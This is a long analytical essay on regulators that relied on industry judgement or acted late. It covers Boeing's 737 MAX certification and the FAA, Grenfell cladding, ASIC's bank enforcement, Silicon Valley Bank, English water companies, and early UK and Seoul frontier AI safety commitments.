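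Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In June 2013, Boeing staff noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative agreed, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the FAA. Boeing's lawyer later replied by letter that those at the meeting had agreed to keep the MCAS name, but omitted that the name was for internal use. At this point the FAA lacked accurate information, because the description it received made the software look less important than it was.

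By 2012, Boeing had reason to worry about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS. In a simulator test that year, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS wrongly moved the stabilizer, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's own delegates knew about the test result but apparently did not pass it on, because no rule required them to. The FAA had again failed to see a risk.

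Boeing nevertheless rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". It assumed pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the stabilizer. Boeing tested this in the simulator by moving the stabilizer, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would have set off several other alarms at once. Because of this rating, Boeing did not have to trace the faults that could cause the movement.

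The FAA originally kept the review of MCAS's safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had been unable to assess Boeing's work on MCAS independently. The panel thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have recognised that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls.

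The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time because of the rating. In December 2015 a representative, whose job was to judge on the FAA's behalf, asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. His colleagues explained the concern away. He had no duty to report it to the FAA, and it did not reach the agency.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, because test flights had shown that the MAX also handled poorly close to a stall at those speeds. It also raised the limit on how far the software could move the stabilizer at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The original version had also needed a second signal, a high force on the aircraft in a tight turn, before it would act, but the new version could act at low speed on the angle sensor alone. The new version could also repeat the movement if the sensor kept giving the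 same reading.

Hours after two senior managers approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In a 2021 settlement that postponed a criminal prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training office about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

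Boeing's secrecy only partly explains the failure, because some people at the FAA knew about the redesign. FAA test pilots took part in flights that it affected, but they did not tell the training office or the office that oversaw Boeing, which needed the information for their decisions. Boeing did not update the relevant certification plans either.

In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot struggled to keep the aircraft level because MCAS kept activating. A representative raised the problem within the company, which made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". By November the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification tasks to Boeing, up from 28 of 87 in 2013. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

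### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX made MCAS push the nose down on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew to switch off the stabilizer motor. After landing, the captain reported other warnings but not that the crew had switched off the motor. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

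The FAA now knew of the fault. It told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor, and Boeing started work on new software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it judged that the reminder would be enough until the software was ready. This was a failure to act, and it is hard to defend given the one-in-a-billion standard.

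On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

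Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If it had, compliance did not produce the outcome the regulations required. The airlines' maintenance and training may have contributed to the crashes, and House investigators described problems at both carriers. But anyone estimating a risk at one in a billion has to allow for ordinary mechanics and pilots.

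Boeing also failed to meet a requirement that left nothing to interpret. The FAA had certified the MAX with an alert that showed when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault after discovering it in 2017. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA knew about the fault and did not tell the agency. The FAA's acting head later confirmed that the alert had to work on every aircraft delivered, but by September 2020 the agency had not penalised Boeing for the fault. Vague wording can't have been the reason for these failures, because the requirement was clear.

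### Few engineers, and managers who overruled them

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, according to the international review. Of these, 24 were engineers and six were senior engineers, which meant about one engineer for every 60 representatives at Boeing. Two technical staff covered each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work. In June 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 staff, including 23 engineers, who had their own certification work as well as oversight.

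The inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee delegated work, and that its inspectors often recorded minor problems such as paperwork errors but missed questions about the loss of critical systems. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing its staff objected that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%, and argued that audits after the event were unlikely to find unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but the MCAS case supports their argument.

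More engineers would have helped only if FAA managers had listened to them. When Boeing was designing the 787, an FAA engineer proposed a steel container around its lithium batteries in case of fire. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to Congress, managers did not back the proposal and let Boeing's representatives decide. The representatives decided it was unnecessary. In January 2013 batteries failed on two 787s, one of which caught fire after landing in Boston. The FAA grounded the model for more than three months, until Boeing enclosed the batteries.

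The 737 MAX's rudder cable is a purer example of principles-based regulation, because the requirement was a principle. FAA regulations require "design precautions" to minimise the hazard from fragments when an engine breaks apart. In 1989 such fragments cut the lines that worked the controls of a DC-10, and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 1997 the FAA told Boeing that new or more powerful engines on the 737 would lead it to re-examine how well the design protected the controls. When the MAX arrived with new engines, at least six FAA specialists refused to agree that Boeing could comply without changing the design. An expert panel inside the agency supported them in January 2017. The responsible manager noted the panel's advice, decided that the FAA had followed its procedures, and closed the matter.

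The FAA's own experts had identified and assessed the problem with the cable, but their managers would not act on that assessment. Managers are entitled to disagree with specialists, and nobody has died because of the cable. Still, a word like "minimise" made their decision easier to defend than it would have been under a rule that set a fixed distance between engine and cable.

People at both Boeing and the FAA reported pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. In an FAA survey completed in 2020, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been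 more likely to reply. Most respondents also said their immediate manager supported safety, which fits the complaint that decisions were changed higher up.

The FAA's penalties were small too. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement cases open against Boeing, many about known problems the company had failed to correct. It settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke its promises over the next five years. In 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of that additional amount. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit between 2010 and 2015.

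### The defence of delegation

Unlike the House investigators, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it. The committee did not think the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had treated it as an entirely new aircraft. It recommended improvements, including requiring manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, but warned that radical change could damage the cooperation and expertise behind the industry's safety record.

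The committee had good arguments. The FAA could not have hired enough specialists to repeat the work of Boeing's 1,500 representatives, and aviation regulators in other countries delegate too. Boeing developed the 787, the MAX and a new version of the 747 under the 2005 system. The FAA grounded the first two, as the House investigators pointed out, but the new 747 had no comparable trouble.

A defence of delegation in general does not justify the way the FAA delegated to Boeing. The FAA let Boeing approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans from the start, which the international review did not find to be common with other manufacturers. The system was also supposed to reserve new and critical features for the FAA. MCAS was both new and critical, but the FAA could recognise this only if Boeing described and classified it correctly. When a regulator uses a firm's own risk ratings to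 decide what to examine, misplaced trust leads to fewer checks, as it did with the FSA's ARROW scores.

### The 2020 law

Congress accepted much of the House's criticism but kept delegation. It tried to repair each of the three steps with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020.

Manufacturers must now disclose to the FAA any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. This rule would have covered MCAS whatever Boeing called it. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions, including those about pilots. It must also approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. The law made it illegal for a company's managers to interfere with those people and set penalties for doing so.

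The act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking and displaying warnings to the crew. The FAA had let Boeing leave this system off the MAX because of the expense. When Boeing missed the deadline for two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, Congress exempted both on condition that the whole MAX fleet would eventually get better protection against false sensor readings and a way to silence false stall warnings.

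### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. According to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*, investigators linked the failure to missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. Factory workers had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had recorded the work. The investigators also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing fix repeated failures to document the removal of parts.

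This accident suggests that ending delegation would not be enough on its own. After the two crashes, the FAA had taken back responsibility for issuing each new MAX's airworthiness certificate, the last approval before delivery. An FAA employee had therefore approved this aircraft a little over two months before the panel came off. But the mistake had happened earlier, on the production line, and by the time an inspector saw the finished aircraft, the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been.

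An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported the following month. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing's written safety procedures followed international guidance but were complex and kept changing, and that many employees did not understand their part in them. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety.

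Boeing had reorganised its representatives to make them more independent, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. This problem is closely tied to the basic design of the 2005 system, in which Boeing sets the pay of people who act for the FAA, although the FAA can approve them and forbid others to threaten them.

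An incident from the same period suggests that pressure on representatives continued after the law passed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a representative had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee had pressed the representative to sign it off anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

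### Which powers Boeing has regained

Soon after the door plug accident, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month, which was its strongest response. A cap is easy to check, removes a reason to hurry, and costs a company with thousands of unfilled orders far more than the fines did. For much of 2024, however, the cap made little direct difference because Boeing's output fell well below it, as Fortune (2025) noted.

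The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines. In May 2026 it supported a further rise to 47. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company had tested its system at that rate before the final review and hoped to reach 63 a month eventually, AviationPros reported. He also acknowledged that Boeing's main 737 factory could not build 57 a month with its current safety and quality processes, so the company needed another production line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the FAA had added the 737 to the production certificate for the Everett factory, where that line is located. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from there.

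The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years in May 2025, then returned the power to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing in stages. From 29 September that year, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to spend more time on earlier stages of production. In eight months of data, the agency found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. Boeing has issued all the certificates for both models since 20 July 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

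Alternating weeks gave the FAA a better test than regulators usually have, because the same factories were building the same models throughout. The test's main weakness is that Boeing knew about it and had a strong incentive to behave well while it lasted. It also covered only the final check on each finished aircraft, whereas the failures over MCAS happened years earlier, when engineers were classifying hazards and deciding what to tell the FAA.

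The FAA has kept more of the work of certifying designs. When it certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas in which it had relied on Boeing for the first MAX. It had also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and a system that could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet. The process took almost ten years. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October (Associated Press, *FAA clears the way for airlines*, 2026). That approval triggered the new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

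The FAA's willingness to say no to Boeing is harder to assess than its technical work. Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the United States has only one maker of large airliners. "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful," the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in May 2026 when discussing the higher production rate (Miami Herald, 2026). British ministers had said much the same about London's banks before 2007. The FAA inspected Boeing's production lines before each increase, while the FSA rarely made similar checks on a bank's plans for growth. But the FAA cannot credibly threaten to close Boeing, so its power depends on being prepared to use lesser measures again, such as the production cap.

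## Regulators that were warned and acted late, 2016 to 2026

FAA specialists recognised the danger to the 737 MAX's rudder cable, but a manager closed the matter. Officials responsible for fire safety in England learned in 2001 how violently one kind of cladding panel burned, but builders could still buy it when they refurbished Grenfell Tower more than a decade later.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of mostly council flats in west London. On 14 June 2017 a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the cladding outside and reached the top of the building about half an hour after the first emergency call. The fire killed 72 people.

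The building regulations set the principle that external walls had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick concluded in 2019 that Grenfell Tower's external walls had failed this test and had helped the fire spread.

But designers usually worked from the government's guidance, and many treated it as law. It required the surface of a tall building's walls to meet a standard called Class 0, which laboratories tested by burning small samples. Grenfell's panels had a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The aluminium could protect the plastic in a small test but not in a large fire. Officials later argued that the guidance's restriction on "filler material" in tall buildings covered the plastic inside a panel, but few designers had understood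 it that way. The harm came from a poor rule that people used in place of a sound principle.

The government had several chances to correct the guidance. In 1999 a cladding fire killed a man in Scotland, and a committee of MPs recommended that cladding on tall buildings should be non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test. In a large-scale test in 2001, panels like Grenfell's burned violently although they met Class 0. The department in charge of building regulations kept the result confidential and did not tighten the guidance. After a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked the department to make the guidance clearer, but it had still not finished the work when Grenfell burned. In 2014 cladding specialists told the official responsible for the guidance that builders were using these panels on tall buildings. He agreed to publish a clarification but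 never did.

The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the department was well aware of the risks by 2016 and failed to act on them. It put much of the blame on the government's drive for deregulation. From 2013, officials who proposed a regulation that cost businesses money had to find savings worth twice as much elsewhere. The inquiry found that under this policy "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Lord Pickles, the minister in charge from 2010 to 2015, testified that the policy had exempted fire safety, but the inquiry found that his officials and documents from the time contradicted him.

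Reluctance was only part of the explanation. The department had left fire safety guidance largely to one official, who did not pass on the most serious warnings to his superiors. The panels' manufacturer, Arconic, had concealed test results showing how badly they burned when bent into the boxlike shape used at Grenfell. The council inspector who checked the refurbishment therefore knew much less than the department did. He was also handling as many as 130 projects at a time, and he approved the work without establishing whether the walls complied.

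His employer, the local council, owned the tower. Building Control Independent Panel (2026), set up on the inquiry's recommendation, described this as a conflict of interest and found another in the wider system. Since the 1980s, developers in England have been able to hire a private company instead of the council to check their buildings. Both kinds of checker can lose business if they are strict, much as in New Zealand before its leaky homes. In 2012 and 2013 the government also removed several requirements for builders to notify the council at key stages of the work, which made it easier to miss an inspection.

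The repairs will take many years. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported that making England's taller residential buildings safe would cost an estimated £16.6 billion. By October 2026 the government was monitoring 4,697 blocks for possible cladding work, 12% more than in January (Loc, 2026, *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*).

### The Building Safety Regulator

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres. The ban is a specific rule, and an inspector can check compliance from a product's fire rating. Parliament kept the principles for everything else about tall buildings and created a stronger body, the Building Safety Regulator, to check that they are met.

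Since October 2023, nobody has been allowed to start building a residential tower of at least 18 metres or seven storeys until the regulator has approved the design, a stage called gateway 2. Residents may not move in until the regulator has approved the finished building at gateway 3. Major work on existing towers also needs approval. Johnson and Bool's *Unpacking the Building Safety Regulator reforms that aim to unlock high-rise delays* gives the legal time limit at gateway 2 as 12 weeks for a new building and eight for an existing one.

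The regulator far exceeded these limits. In 2025 a House of Lords committee heard repeated complaints of decisions that took more than nine months, according to Tuahene (2025) in *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*. The delays also held up the removal of dangerous cladding, so strict checking was keeping some residents in unsafe flats. The causes included a shortage of skilled staff, inconsistent decisions and too little guidance on what a good application looks like, according to Parry (2025) in *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings*. Applicants complained that the regulator had rejected applications for lacking information that was in the file but hard to find. The same teams were checking bathroom renovations, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays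 unacceptable says Lords committee*.

From the summer of 2025 the regulator hired more inspectors of its own, gave applicants account managers and set up an Innovation Unit to handle new buildings. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reported that in a year the unit's median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 and its approval rate rose from 39% to 91%. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 the median approval time was down to 20 weeks for new buildings and 32 for repairs to existing ones, still well over the legal limits.

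The approval rate flatters the process, because it leaves out applications that the regulator rejected as invalid or that applicants withdrew. From May to August 2026 the regulator approved 82% of the 340 applications it decided. The trade body FIS (2026) counted another 300 that were invalid or withdrawn. The share of all these applications that ended in approval was

0.82 × 340 ÷ (340 + 300) = 0.44

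or 44%. Most of the 300 were for smaller works. For new buildings alone, the same calculation gives about 68%.

A higher approval rate could mean that developers are submitting better designs or that the regulator is asking less of them. Inspections during construction would help to show which, but the regulator has not yet published figures on enforcement. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that no new building that went through gateway 2 had reached its final assessment by November. The same publication opens with the number of homes approved. Hansard records that in December 2025 a minister told MPs the regulator was important to the government's plan for 1.5 million new homes. HSE faced similar pressure in 1995, when it measured its progress by how many safety cases it had accepted.

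Most buildings are outside this regime, and their developers still choose who checks them. The Building Control Independent Panel recommended ending that choice in the long term. Jessica Tresham, a construction lawyer, wrote that the government agreed with the panel's principles in July 2026 but does not expect a planned single construction regulator to start work before 2028.

### Australia's banks and "why not litigate?"

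Australian law requires a licensed financial company to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". For years, the country's biggest banks and the wealth manager AMP charged customers, including some who had died, for financial advice they did not receive. In some cases the company knew the customer was dead.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces this law, published a report on the practice in October 2016, after investigating for more than a year. By then it was also arranging refunds with the companies. It did not sue a major bank over the fees until September 2018, after a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, had questioned bank executives about them in public.

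Hayne's interim report, published that month, concluded that ASIC's starting point seemed to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?" Even its infringement notices, a kind of on-the-spot fine, were outcomes it had agreed with the bank. ASIC was quicker to prosecute small companies. According to ifa's *ASIC the best deal maker in town*, 70% of its enforcement outcomes came from one team that mainly prosecuted company directors for failing to help liquidators. That offence is clearly defined, and the prosecutor does not have to prove intent. An agency that counts its successes will naturally prefer such cases to arguing with a bank about fairness.

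ASIC had a partial legal excuse for acting late. Until March 2019, a company that breached the "efficiently, honestly and fairly" duty faced no fine. ASIC could suspend or cancel the company's licence, but doing so to a major bank would have harmed millions of customers. ASIC could still have sued over misleading statements, and it later did.

In *Final Report*, Hayne (2019) told ASIC to begin by asking "why not litigate?" If it had a reasonable prospect of proving a breach, it should assume that a court would decide the consequences. He wanted "public denunciation of, and punishment for, wrongdoing", though Corporate Compliance Insights noted that he did not rule out settlements. He thought the law had accumulated so many exceptions that people lost sight of basic norms such as acting fairly, and he did not blame broad principles for the scandal.

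ASIC had adopted the phrase before his final report. In August 2019 ASIC commissioner Hughes (2019) described a new Office of Enforcement, faster cases and stronger penalties in *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*. Parliament had raised the maximum penalty for a company to as much as A$525 million.

ASIC lost the best-known case of this period, which had begun in 2017. The law required lenders to assess whether a loan would be "unsuitable" for the borrower. Westpac had assessed more than 260,000 home loans with a system that relied on a benchmark for household spending instead of the expenses customers had declared. In 2018 Westpac agreed to pay A$35 million, but the judge refused to approve the deal because the two sides had not agreed on what the bank had done wrong. After a trial in 2019 he ruled that the law let lenders decide how to make the assessment. He observed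 that borrowers could spend less on food to afford a house, giving the example of someone who ate Wagyu beef with fine shiraz. ASIC lost its appeal by two judges to one.

Other cases went better because the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) was now willing to go to court. National Australia Bank had to pay A$57.5 million in 2020 for charging fees for advice it did not give, and Westpac had to pay A$113 million in 2022 for misconduct that included charging dead customers. ASIC had known about some of this for years.

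The policy lasted less than three years. In August 2021 the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, asked ASIC to support the economy's recovery from the pandemic, and ASIC dropped the slogan. Complaints of weak enforcement soon returned. The Parliament of Australia's *Enforcement outcomes and dispute resolution*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry's 2024 report, examined ASIC's use of its powers. The report recommended splitting the agency in two.

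ASIC did not fully return to its old habits. In September 2025 the bank ANZ admitted misconduct that again included keeping fees charged to dead customers, and agreed to penalties of A$240 million. ASIC and ANZ negotiated this figure but had to ask a judge to approve it in open court. By the end of 2022, six large institutions had paid or offered customers A$4.7 billion in compensation for bad advice and for advice they never received.

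### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors can demand changes before a bank breaks a numerical limit, because the law also requires banks to operate in a "safe and sound" manner. Federal Reserve supervisors used that power too slowly at Silicon Valley Bank.

SVB took deposits from technology companies, and its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 to more than $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose quickly in 2022. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so most customers had a reason to withdraw their money. The government protected all the deposits, at an initial estimated cost of $20 billion to the insurance fund.

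When SVB failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of problems a bank has to fix. That was about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, shows how slowly the supervisors moved from noticing a problem to forcing a change:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how SVB planned for withdrawals, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory |
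| May 2022 | Issued three findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded its management and began drafting an agreement to make it improve |
| November 2022 | Told SVB that they planned to issue a finding on interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had issued neither the agreement nor that finding when the bank failed |

SVB's own model had shown too much interest-rate risk. In April 2022 the bank changed the model's assumptions, which lowered the reported risk without changing the bonds it held. Ten years earlier, a new model had similarly lowered the reported risk of positions held by JPMorgan's London traders.

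The Federal Reserve (2023) found that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and did not do enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses they did find. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also blamed a change in policy after Congress eased the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. The interviews are useful evidence of how the work felt, but these employees had a reason to share the blame with their superiors.

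The review also estimated that SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets required in December 2022 under the liquidity rule in place before the changes. That rule might therefore have forced supervisors to have an argument they were putting off.

American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* disputed Barr's emphasis, arguing that inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises mattered more than the 2018 reform. Inflation and higher rates explain why the bonds lost value, but every American bank faced the same rates, and very few had SVB's combination of long-term bonds and uninsured depositors from one industry. The banking industry's criticism of the 31 findings was stronger. Many concerned procedures and governance, and critics thought these had distracted supervisors from asking whether SVB could survive higher rates and a run.

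Michelle Bowman, who took over Barr's job in June 2025, largely accepted the second argument. That autumn she told supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and paperwork. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026, and it changed its rating system so that a large bank with one deficient rating out of three can still count as "well managed". SVB would have counted as well managed under this rule in August 2022, when its only deficient rating was for governance.

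Focusing on fewer, larger risks would have helped supervisors at SVB if they had then acted on them. But SVB did not deal with its interest-rate risk partly because its governance was weak, and supervisors who must show a material financial threat before objecting may have to wait until the losses are visible.

### Water companies in England

English water companies have a legal duty to keep their areas "effectually drained". They may release untreated sewage into rivers and the sea only in exceptional conditions, such as unusually heavy rain. Since privatisation in 1989, Ofwat has regulated their prices and finances, while the Environment Agency has policed pollution and a separate inspectorate has checked drinking water.

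The authorities relied heavily on what the companies told them. From about 2010 the companies took their own samples to show whether sewage works met their permits. Southern Water's staff manipulated the process for years, partly by making sure no water was flowing when a sample was due. In 2019 Ofwat made the company pay £126 million, almost all of it through lower bills. The Environment Agency lost more than half its government funding for environmental protection during the 2010s.

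In November 2021 several water companies admitted that they might be releasing sewage illegally. Ofwat opened an investigation but did not impose its first penalties until 2025. It fined Thames Water, the largest company, £122.7 million, partly for improper dividends. Thames had about £17 billion of debt by then and could not easily pay, so Ofwat let it postpone most of the payment.

Every five years, Ofwat sets the prices water companies may charge, basing its cost estimates mainly on statistical comparisons between companies. A model predicts what an efficient company would spend, given factors such as the length of its pipes and how densely its customers live. This helps to expose a company that spends more than its peers, but it is poor at detecting neglect that they all share. Suppose every company needs to spend £100 million a year on maintaining its pipes but spends only £60 million.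 The model will predict £60 million, and no company will look unusual. The National Audit Office calculated in 2025 that at the current rate, companies would take 700 years to replace the country's water mains.

The government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the system. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), which he led, recommended merging the regulators and giving each company its own supervisory team. Each team would learn about its company's pipes, finances and managers, and Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, noted that the teams' findings would feed into price reviews and performance targets. The statistical comparisons would continue alongside this work. Grant Thornton's *Independent Water Commission* traced the supervisory approach to financial regulation.

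In finance, the FSA had a team for RBS and still did not restrain the bank. A dedicated team gives the regulator better information, but its members will spend years working with the same managers. Whether they press those managers depends on what their own superiors reward.

Parliament had already strengthened enforcement through the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025, which let regulators ban executives' bonuses, made it easier to imprison people who obstruct investigations, and lowered the standard of proof for some penalties. On the day the commission reported, ministers said they would abolish Ofwat. They also promised to replace companies' self-monitoring with published real-time data, according to Mondaq's *Independent Water Commission final report*. CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* (2025) reported that ministers planned a white paper for that autumn. They published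 it in January 2026. It adopted company-specific teams and added a chief engineer and regular checks on the condition of infrastructure. Creating the new regulator requires another act of Parliament.

### Reluctance and lack of skill

An agency's response to changed circumstances can show whether it had been unwilling or unable to act. The Building Safety Regulator became much faster once it had more inspectors and clearer procedures, so it had mostly been unable to act sooner. ASIC began suing banks over fees it already knew about after a royal commission embarrassed it. The UK government banned combustible cladding 18 months after the Grenfell fire, although it had seen such panels burn in 2001. In the last two cases, public pressure had changed more than knowledge had, which suggests the delays were due to reluctance.

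An agency with competing duties has a respectable reason to wait. Ofwat had to protect customers from high bills and ensure that companies could pay for their pipes, and postponing repairs kept bills down for a while. Better engineers could have told Ofwat how quickly the pipes were decaying, but not how much customers should pay to replace them. Prospect's *Lords report shows the government must take urgent action* (2024) says that a House of Lords committee advised governments that year to stop overloading regulators with objectives and to explain which should come first. Kensington and Chelsea council had a sharper conflict, because enforcing the regulations at Grenfell meant acting against its own project.

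Of the causes of late action, growth duties are the easiest to exaggerate. Ofwat had no formal duty to consider economic growth until 2024, after most of the sewage failures had happened. No statute required fire safety officials to put businesses' costs first, but ministers made their priorities clear anyway, and Federal Reserve staff described a similar shift in expectations. Repealing a growth duty would therefore not be enough to protect a regulator from pressure to be lenient.

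Fear of losing in court is more closely tied to an agency's skill, since a better legal team wins more often. But the fear can make an agency turn down cases that are worth bringing. Suppose ASIC can settle for A$1 million or spend A$5 million on a lawsuit with a 50% chance of a A$50 million penalty. After costs, the lawsuit is worth A$20 million on average. An official whose superiors count a settlement as a success and a defeat as a scandal will still settle. Defeats also have some value, because they show Parliament where a principle is too weak. But after ASIC lost to Westpac, the government proposed repealing most of the lending law instead of strengthening it, though the repeal never passed.

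Supervisors can keep seeking consensus even when they are capable and have a strong case. SVB's supervisors spent more than six months drafting an agreement with a bank they had already downgraded. Negotiation is often sensible because it is quick and keeps information flowing, while a firm will soon share less with a supervisor who goes to court over every fault. But negotiation works badly without a deadline after which the supervisor imposes a penalty or restriction, because the firm gains by prolonging the discussion.

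## How frontier AI laws came to rely on developers' judgement, 2023 to 2026

ASIC and Ofwat were slow to enforce existing law, whereas Britain's first plan for AI consisted of principles with no legal force of their own. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) listed five: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions and seek redress. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and left existing regulators to apply the principles to the industries they already oversaw. They expected to give those regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, but only if the voluntary approach did not work.

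These principles were much weaker than the FSA's, because a company that ignored them risked a penalty only if it also broke some other law.

The plan regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself, on the reasoning that a chatbot is more dangerous when it gives medical advice than when it summarises an article. This works for a hospital's diagnostic software, because a health regulator already knows hospitals, but less well for a general-purpose model that the same company may sell to hospitals, banks and programmers. In February 2024 the UK government conceded that its principles could miss significant risks from such models because they did not clearly fall within any one regulator's remit, as Mayer Brown's *A principles-based approach* (2024) explained. In the government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, ministers made a case for binding requirements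 on the few companies developing the most capable models, though they thought it too early to impose any.

### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework describing which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold.

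Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of a model before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" and explains how it will keep the model below them. It promises not to develop or release the model if it cannot do so. The company chooses the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

Like offshore oil companies, the Seoul signatories estimated their own risks, but they also chose the limit on those risks. In the offshore industry, HSE had its own view of the highest risk a worker should face.

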